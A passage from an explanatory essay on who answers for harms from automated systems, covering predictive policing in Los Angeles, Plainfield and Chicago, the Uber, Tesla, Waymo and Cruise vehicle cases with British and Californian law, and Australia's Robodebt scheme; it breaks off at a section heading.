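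Mohler and colleagues also report that patrols following the software reduced crime by 7.4%, or about four crimes per division per week, while patrols following the analysts had no statistically significant effect. This result is less secure. The two estimated effects differ by less than the standard error of the difference, so the trial doesn't show that the software's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts'. Random assignment also decided only which map officers received, and they visited the boxes when they had time. Officers have more time to patrol when crime is low, which may explain some of the link between more patrolling and less crime. Five of the seven authors, including two of PredPol's founders, held stock in the company, and the other two worked for police forces that took part in the research.

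According to Semsar and colleagues, a later analysis of the Los Angeles trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between days that used the software and days that used human analysts. They note that the analysis didn't examine where police became concentrated over time. It also compared the software only with the analysts, so it could not detect a bias that both shared.

The best-known evidence against the software comes from Plainfield, New Jersey. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with reported crimes and found that fewer than 100 matched. That success rate, below 0.5%, partly reflects how many predictions the software made. It made 80 a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day, so even if every crime had matched a prediction, the rate would have been only about 1.4%.

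The share of crimes that the software anticipated is a fairer measure. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) puts it at 34 out of 336, or 10%, and calls this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The Los Angeles figure of 4.7% can't be compared directly, because the share of crime that falls inside the boxes depends on how much of a city they cover. Together, the two studies suggest that the software could pick locations better than an analyst and still be of little use to a small police force with few crimes to predict.

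Plainfield's police also said that they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols. Their records show officers at only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials called those visits coincidences. If the police are right, the software had no effect on where officers patrolled, and the main loss was the subscription, which cost $20,500 for the first year.

### Chicago's list of people

The Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List tried to predict who would be involved in a shooting. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the first version, which used arrest records to score people. A person's score rose if police had once arrested them with someone who was later murdered, or with an associate of that victim. In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list and asked district commanders to act on it.

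Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The commanders had no specific guidance on what to do about the people listed. Nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the presentations that the researchers watched at the department's performance meetings. In most districts, the intervention amounted to telling officers to contact the people on the list.

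The researchers compared those 426 people with others who had similar scores and arrest histories but were not on the list. The programme was meant to prevent shootings, but being listed made no measurable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Listed people were, however, 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, according to the BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. Another possible explanation is that the department picked the names partly from its own intelligence, so officers may already have known things about these people that the data didn't include.

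The list then grew, and by July 2018 it included scores for 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone whom Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, even if the arrest was for a minor, non-violent offence. A gunshot victim with no arrests did not, because the department gave identification numbers only to people it had arrested. The scores counted arrests even when they had not led to a conviction. This allowed a feedback loop, in which an arrest that the list prompted could raise the person's next score.

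The department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, but the scores continued to circulate. All sworn officers could look them up. From March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports, and the department sometimes sent them to prosecutors. Senior staff wrongly told the inspector general that no outside agency had access to them. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16.3% were confirmed members in the department's own data. Under department policy, someone who received an official warning because of a score could face harsher charges after a later arrest.

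RAND evaluated only the first version. By the time RAND published its evaluation, the department said it was already using the fifth. Nobody evaluated versions two to five. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

### What police use now

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime prediction code. In the United States, place-based forecasting is now often one feature of a larger patrol-management product, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which police forces use it.

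Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that at least 32 British police forces had used tools to predict where crime is likely, and 11 had used tools that score individuals. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for a map, due by 2030, that would predict where crime is likely across England and Wales.

Police in much of Spain use VioGén, which estimates the risk that someone reported for violence against a partner will attack again. The result influences how much protection the victim gets, so a score that is too low can be as harmful as one that is too high. Several German states use software from the American company Palantir to search across police databases. The software mainly finds links between people and events rather than forecasting crime, but it can still direct police attention to someone who has done nothing wrong.

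The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol uses a network of cameras to record number plates and an algorithm to flag vehicles as suspicious based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. The officer typically gives a different reason for the stop, such as speeding or failing to signal, so the driver may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

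### Who can be questioned after a stop

Suppose an officer stops a man walking home at 11 p.m. inside one of the day's 20 boxes, searches him and finds nothing. The man wants to know why this happened to him. Four people or organisations could each answer part of that question.

The officer can explain why she stopped this man and not someone else on the street. American law requires her to have reasonable suspicion about him in particular. His presence in a high-crime area can count toward that suspicion but is not enough on its own. She probably can't explain why the forecast box was there. The force's crime analyst can say which types of crime went into the forecast and how many earlier incidents were nearby, but may not know how the software weighed them.

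The chief decided to buy the system and can be asked whether anyone tested it locally, whether its data included crimes that officers had discovered themselves, and whether the force recorded which patrols followed a forecast. Researchers have published descriptions of the feedback loop since 2016, so a chief who buys such a system today should know about it. The vendor chose the model and can explain its assumptions, but the vendor knows nothing about the man and may have shut down, as Geolitica did.

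Usually, no record connects the forecast to the stop. The Markup asked 38 police departments for data on where officers had patrolled, and only Plainfield supplied more than a day's worth. None of the other 37 could identify an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. Plainfield officials said they never used the software to direct patrols, but Geolitica's website quoted a former sergeant there who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the software's boxes. Without better records, the man who was searched can't establish whether software had anything to do with it. This is an accountability gap, because people made each of these choices and could have been required to write them down.

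A court can more easily hold someone to account when software names a suspect and an officer acts on it. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit over his arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police in the city of Florence had arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Osorio says the detective relied only on a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. The judge held that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from paying damages.

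The ruling doesn't find the detective liable, and it concerns a different technology. Facial recognition suggests a suspect for a past crime, so an officer can check the suggestion, for example by finding out where the suspect was that day. Nobody can check a forecast about a street in the same way. The detective also had a clear duty, since the complaint says that department policy allowed officers to use a match only as a lead. The court's reasoning would apply most directly to an officer who arrested someone solely because of a high risk score. It would help the man in the box less, because the officer who stopped him would probably give another reason for the stop.

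### What the EU has banned

The European Union's AI Act bans one kind of predictive policing. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's introductory text gives examples of these characteristics, including nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban also covers selling such a system or putting it into service, so a vendor can't avoid it by leaving the final decision to its customer.

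The article exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. Detectives may therefore use software to help analyse evidence they already have against a suspect, but not to pick a suspect from the population on the basis of a profile alone.

Forecasts about places are generally outside the ban because they don't assess a person. PredPol's boxes would have been lawful, even with their feedback loop. If police used a neighbourhood's score to rate its residents, the ban could apply, because the software would then be assessing individuals by their address.

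The ban's scope depends largely on the word "solely". A police force could argue that a score falls outside the ban because it also uses recorded incidents, or because an officer reviews it and adds other information. That argument is fairly strong for VioGén, which starts from a victim's report of a specific assault. It would be weaker for Chicago's first list, which could give someone a high score because of whom police had once arrested them with. The later versions are harder to classify, because they counted a person's own arrests for violence but didn't check whether those arrests had led to convictions. Scores outside the ban can still be regulated under the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

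## Who answers when an automated vehicle crashes?

An automated vehicle logs its speed, steering and sensor readings, so after a crash investigators can often reconstruct what the software and the person in the car were each doing, to a fraction of a second. They may still disagree about who should answer for the crash. That depends partly on whose job it was to drive, and companies divide that job between people and software in several ways.

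### Who has the job of driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). The middle levels matter most for responsibility. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must watch the road constantly and correct its mistakes. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, where driverless taxis operate, nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within the area and conditions it was built for.

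People still help run driverless taxis. Waymo, the largest American operator, employs remote staff who respond to requests from its cars, for example about which lane is open at roadworks. The company says these workers advise the cars but do not steer them. Their advice can still cause harm. In January 2024 a Waymo taxi in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction, and a moped rider who had started to cross the junction fell. A remote worker sees the street through cameras and has usually had no part in what the car did before it requested help.

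### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the software, was in the driver's seat. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classes the car as Level 3, but Uber had designed the software to drive an entire fixed route, which is closer to Level 4. Under either label, Vasquez had in practice the duties of a Level 2 driver, because Uber required her to watch the road throughout.

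The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead; software classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Has just looked down |
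| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and between predicting no movement and movement along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Unknown object", now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
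| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; one-second delay on braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez takes the wheel | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but failed to predict her path because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It treated an object with no history as stationary or as moving along its lane like ordinary traffic. The software could classify people as pedestrians, but it did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

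Uber's engineers had also limited how hard the software could brake. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second before acting, so that a false alarm would not make the car stop violently. If braking within Uber's limit could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked to the limit. If not, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. Nothing alerted the supervisor when the one-second delay began, although Uber was relying on her to act during it.

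A television show had been streaming to Vasquez's phone for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. But her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). On either account she was not watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

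Other people had made that lapse more dangerous. Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, an independent British laboratory, tested the standard car on a track with a dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

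About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division and seldom checked the video from the cameras pointed at its supervisors. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video. Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval before testing.

### One prosecution

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, and returned the case for a decision on other charges. The NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months later.

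Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, saying that once it put her in the car alone, a crash was a matter of when, not if. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", NHPR reported. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

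The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign fault, so this ranking is not a finding that she was mainly to blame. Federal law also keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. The ranking can't be turned into shares of blame either, because any of several changes could have prevented the death: an attentive supervisor, the Volvo's own brakes, or the software Uber was using six months later, which in Uber's simulation braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

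### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person working with an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, protecting the system as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although frozen speed sensors had started the emergency and Airbus already knew that they could freeze.

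Elish expects operators to become moral crumple zones, taking the blame for a system's failure, when an accident is sudden and public and a person was visibly at the controls. This didn't happen in the Therac-25 case. The operators had no way to tell that the machine was giving overdoses, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The Tempe crash met both conditions, and within days the police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault.

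Elish wrote before the NTSB published its full findings, which make Vasquez a weaker example than she first appeared. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones, had been trained for the job, and could probably have prevented the crash by looking up. She therefore meets the control and knowledge conditions for a good deal of blame. A better example would be a supervisor who conscientiously watched the screen and the road but relied on the alarm to tell her when the software had failed. In the Uber crash, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to stop the car.

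Uber's managers meet the same two conditions. In the eleven months before March 2018, the company caught 18 supervisors breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it knew that people in this job stopped paying attention. Its training course covered jaywalking pedestrians, but its software made no allowance for them. After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo to run both braking systems together, put a second person back in the car and installed a device that chimes when the driver looks away. These changes took nine months, so the company could have made them before the crash. By the standard Thompson applies to officials, managers who knew all this and still relied on one unwatched person were negligent.

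Vasquez deserved most of the blame she received. The problem was that she was the only one convicted of a crime. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that she acted negligently, but that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. They add that responsibility is a matter of degree, and that someone can bear some of the fault without bearing all of it.

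Some of her fault probably belongs to the job, too, because people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of this. That is a better excuse for losing concentration than for watching a television show. The case against Uber is also weakened by the fact that investigators described what the company failed to do but did not identify who had decided it. The head of operations was supposed to double as safety manager, and would be the natural person to question first. A prosecutor would have needed to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this person or the company committed a crime, which is much harder than showing that the person supervising the car was looking at a phone.

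### How people split the blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports three studies in which people read about crashes involving cars with two drivers, each either a human or a machine. In one scenario, the first driver correctly kept the car on course, and the second took over and swerved into a pedestrian. Participants held the second driver more responsible, whether it was the human or the machine. Across the studies, they gave machines substantial blame, often as much as they gave humans in the same role.

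The pattern changed when both drivers made a mistake, with the car failing to brake and the person failing to correct it. Participants then blamed the machine less than the person. Level 2 crashes usually happen this way, as did the Tempe crash. The experiments used short written descriptions that left no doubt about what each driver had done, and the software has changed a great deal since 2018. They are evidence of a tendency that could benefit a manufacturer, but they don't show how a jury would react to weeks of testimony about how the company designed and sold the car.

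### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to decide who was responsible for a crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S there on 25 April 2019, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. At about 62 mph, the car went through a flashing red light, passed a stop sign without slowing and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Electrek.

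Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car. A detailed log is of limited use to victims if the manufacturer controls it. The plaintiffs could prove what Autopilot had detected only after an expert they hired recovered the data from the car's computer.

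The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $130 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled.

The split is close to what the experiments would predict, since both driver and car had failed and the driver got most of the blame. But one verdict can't confirm the pattern, and many juries would put most of the blame on a driver who reaches for a phone with his foot on the accelerator anyway. A clearer difference from Tempe is that the plaintiffs did not have to choose a single culprit. Civil law let the jury blame McGee heavily and still make the manufacturer pay, whereas prosecutors in Arizona charged only the person in the driver's seat.

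Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Tesla's supporters filed their arguments in July, while the appeal was pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) says the Chamber's brief opposes requiring carmakers to adopt "non-standard" safety features. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

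That last argument confuses compensation with punishment. The percentages divide up the victims' losses, while punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and someone who contributes a third of a harm can behave worse than the person who contributes the rest. The foundation also contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. If the appeal court agrees, it should overturn the punitive award regardless of the percentages.

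The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026). The effect of that limit depends on whether compensation means Tesla's own share or the victims' full losses. Using Tesla's share, the limit would be about $129 million, which would cut the punitive award by roughly a third. The award would already comply if the limit were based on the full losses, since it would then be about $390 million. The division of fault could therefore affect how much Tesla pays in punitive damages as well as in compensation.

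### When the driver's seat is empty

Waymo's predecessor at Google was developing cars that would hand control back to the driver in difficult situations. Elish recounts that its engineers concluded they could not reasonably solve the problem of handing over to an inattentive person, so they set out to remove the driver altogether. Removing the driver also removed the person whom police, prosecutors and juries were used to blaming.

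In September 2025, police at a drink-driving checkpoint in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it and found nobody inside. They could not write a ticket because their forms were designed for human drivers, so they notified the company. The obstacle was a gap in California's rules, not doubt about who was responsible. Texas traffic law already treated the owner of the driving system as the operator.

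A single software fault can also cause traffic violations across a whole driverless fleet. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 occasions on which Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. When a human driver does this, the police can fine that driver. But every Waymo car ran the same software, so a single ticket meant little and the useful remedy was to change the software across the fleet. Waymo recalled it in December. A shared hiring screen raises the same concern, but a driverless fleet has a single owner who can see all the errors and correct them together.

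In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of an automated taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, and fled. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software then misjudged the type of collision and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Cruise's reports to regulators left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

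Unlike the victim of a hit-and-run driver who escapes, the victim of a driverless taxi can seek redress from a company with records and money. But there may be no individual who did something wrong in the moment. The authorities dealt with Cruise most severely over its honesty. Nobody faced prosecution for the decision to have the car pull over after a collision, which an engineer might reasonably have thought safe.

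### Naming a company in advance, or notifying it afterwards

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance who answers for an automated car's driving. The government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself, and a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. While the system is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors can't charge that person with offences, such as speeding or dangerous driving, that arise from how the car drives itself. The user must still insure the car and take over when alerted, but the alert must allow enough time, which an alarm like Uber's would not. If a taxi needs nobody in the driver's seat, a licensed operator must oversee it.

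Regulators can fine the responsible company or suspend its authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured, and senior managers can also be liable. Cruise's conduct would fit this kind of offence. But the Act does not make the company guilty of dangerous driving in the user's place. It makes the company answerable for the driving whether or not anyone at the company was at fault. This is clearer than the arrangement in Arizona, but it also means that a death may lead to no criminal conviction.

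The Act protects users only when a car counts as driving itself, and a car doesn't count if someone has to monitor it in order to step in immediately. McGee would have had no immunity, because Autopilot needs constant supervision, and neither would Vasquez, who was supervising a prototype. The Act doesn't change the liability of people who have to watch the car. It helps drivers like McGee mainly by banning marketing that could mislead people into thinking a driver-assistance system can drive by itself.

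Under California's AB 1777, in effect since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, normally within 72 hours. Companies must also give emergency workers a way to speak to remote staff, and must direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official request.

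The department can use the notice, which carries no fine, as a record when it decides whether to restrict or withdraw a company's permit. That makes sense for a fleet, since an ordinary ticket would cost Waymo a trivial amount but losing its permit would close its business in the state. The approach depends on the department noticing patterns and acting on them, and New York's experience with its hiring law is a reason not to assume it will.

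The British design makes it easier for an injured person to know whom to question, because she can identify the responsible company without first proving who wrote or configured what. California's has the advantage of being in operation. Most of the British Act's protections remain untested, because the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for bringing the whole Act into force, with permits for pilot taxi services from spring 2026.

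### Would fewer injuries be enough?

Driverless taxis appear to injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless trips with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars were in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo later reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

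Waymo made these comparisons itself, and it chooses where its cars drive. Human crash rates are also hard to estimate, because people don't report every minor collision. These problems could shift the figures, but they would have to be very large to reverse the result. Insurance data also favor Waymo. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Claims are a useful check because they tend to follow legal responsibility, so they leave out many crashes that other drivers caused.

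Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. The US has roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have been involved in only one or two fatal crashes over Waymo's 127 million miles. One company's record also does not establish the safety of another's software, or of supervised systems like Autopilot.

If Waymo's figures are right, a city where human drivers injure 100 people a year might reduce that to 20 by replacing them with a similar fleet. Most of the original 100 could have blamed a careless, drunk or speeding driver, while the 20 might each find that no individual had done anything blameworthy. Having someone to blame matters to victims, but being unhurt matters more, and it would be very hard to justify injuring another 80 people for the sake of giving more victims someone to blame.

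The 20 people injured could object that software makes different mistakes from people, so some of them would have been safe among human drivers, and that a company took that risk with them for profit. This objection gives them a strong claim to compensation and an explanation, though it doesn't show that the city should keep its human drivers. The savings from 80 fewer injuries ought to cover the cost of both.

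A good average safety record also doesn't excuse a particular defect. If Waymo had known that its cars passed stopped school buses and had not fixed the software, it could not have defended itself by citing the pedestrians its cars had avoided hitting elsewhere. A surgeon with an excellent record is still responsible for operating drunk. A city usually doesn't have to choose between safety and assigning responsibility, because naming a responsible company, keeping the logs and giving victims access to them would not make the cars more dangerous.

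Uber could not have used any form of the argument. In 2018 it was testing unfinished software on a public road, with less emergency braking than the standard Volvo. It had no safety record that could have justified the risk to Herzberg.

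## Who was held to account when governments automated benefit decisions?

The Australian and Dutch governments used automated systems that led them to wrongly pursue large numbers of people for money. Both took years to stop, and few individuals faced serious consequences. A government that automates benefit decisions should be easier to hold to account than a hiring platform, because it makes the rules, holds the records and collects the debts. With a hiring platform, the employer and the vendor can each blame the other.

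### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia calculates many benefits from what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office mostly has figures for the whole year. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme, which became known as Robodebt, that estimated fortnightly earnings by spreading a person's earnings evenly across a period, often the whole year.

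For example, a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefit. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, so she is entitled to the full A$600 she receives and owes nothing. Robodebt divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats the result, A$1,000, as her income in every fortnight. On that income she would be entitled to only A$200. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

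Averaging also understates what she earned while she was working, but she claimed no benefit in those fortnights, so she gets no credit to offset the error.

Averaging is accurate for someone whose pay never varies, but many people claim benefits because their work is casual or has stopped. An article in The Conversation points out that students were especially at risk of errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Exact employment dates would have prevented the error in the woman's case, but employers only had to report the financial year in which they paid her.

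### Who had to prove what

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, getting pay details from the employer. Robodebt removed most of that work, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) argues that although Australian law requires the government to prove that a debt exists, the scheme in effect required people to prove that it didn't.

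Disputing a debt was hard. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme described the obstacles in its report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length. People needed evidence of their pay from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some former employers had closed. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

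If the woman in the example ignored the letter, or had moved and never got it, the software averaged her income. It could also average her income if she logged on and truthfully confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, without warning her that her answer would create a debt. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect that it would average most people's incomes by default. Its figures for January 2017 showed that 76% of the people who had been through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

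Beach (2026), the federal judge who approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, said the Australian government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, said the government took A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. The families of several people who died by suicide linked the deaths to the debts.

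### What officials had been told

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing stating that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to the Cabinet's spending committee in March, which the committee approved, no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that officials would not change how they assessed income.

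By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had opened an inquiry. The Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort and cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely said the scheme had since changed to address the concerns raised in it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully.

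A tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. But each decision settled only one person's case, and the department carried on averaging everyone else's income. The Robodebt scheme ended only after the government's top legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, confirmed in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant tribunal decisions and making sure that senior officials saw them.

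### What happened to the people in charge

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It referred six people, in a sealed chapter, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal agency, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, an inspector found that the agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired judge reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner then investigated all six. The agency published the results in March 2026 in *Operation Myrtleford*.

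| Person | Position | Subject of the referral | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Cabinet not learning about averaging in 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services officials about averaging |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | Not corrupt |
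| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Legal advice in 2017 and 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services | Misleading Cabinet in 2015; concealment from the Ombudsman in 2017 | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services, later prime minister | Allowing Cabinet to be misled in 2015 | Not corrupt |

Withnell and Wilson had already retired. The agency did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. It can compel witnesses to answer its questions, but prosecutors can't use the key admissions it obtained this way as evidence in a criminal trial.

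The two inquiries disagreed most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission said that he had read in February that the plan needed legislation, saw the opposite stated in a March proposal, and should have asked why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that the proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in a few weeks of budget meetings, and that ministers had to rely on department heads who had signed off on the details. It added that if he had asked, officials would probably have told him they now understood how the scheme complied with the law.

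That last point is weaker than the others, because Morrison might have had a duty to ask a question even if it would not have stopped Robodebt. The argument about workload is a better defence against a charge of dishonesty, which is what the agency had to decide, than against a charge that he failed as a minister. The second charge is harder to answer because the proposal affected hundreds of thousands of people and he had recently read a warning about it. The agency itself notes that under Australia's system of government a minister must answer to parliament for a department's mistakes even when the minister did nothing wrong. The haulage firm's new head of hiring was answerable without blame in the same way.

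The agency agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms and called the scheme serious maladministration, but under its governing law that is not in itself corruption. In 2024, a separate inquiry into public servants' conduct found that Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, had breached the public service code. SBS reported that the inquiry found the same of ten other officials but did not name them. Campbell and Leon had both left the public service by then. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law so that former officials could face a formal disciplinary declaration.

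In March 2026 the Attorney-General told parliament that all the investigations arising from the Royal Commission were complete.

### Who paid

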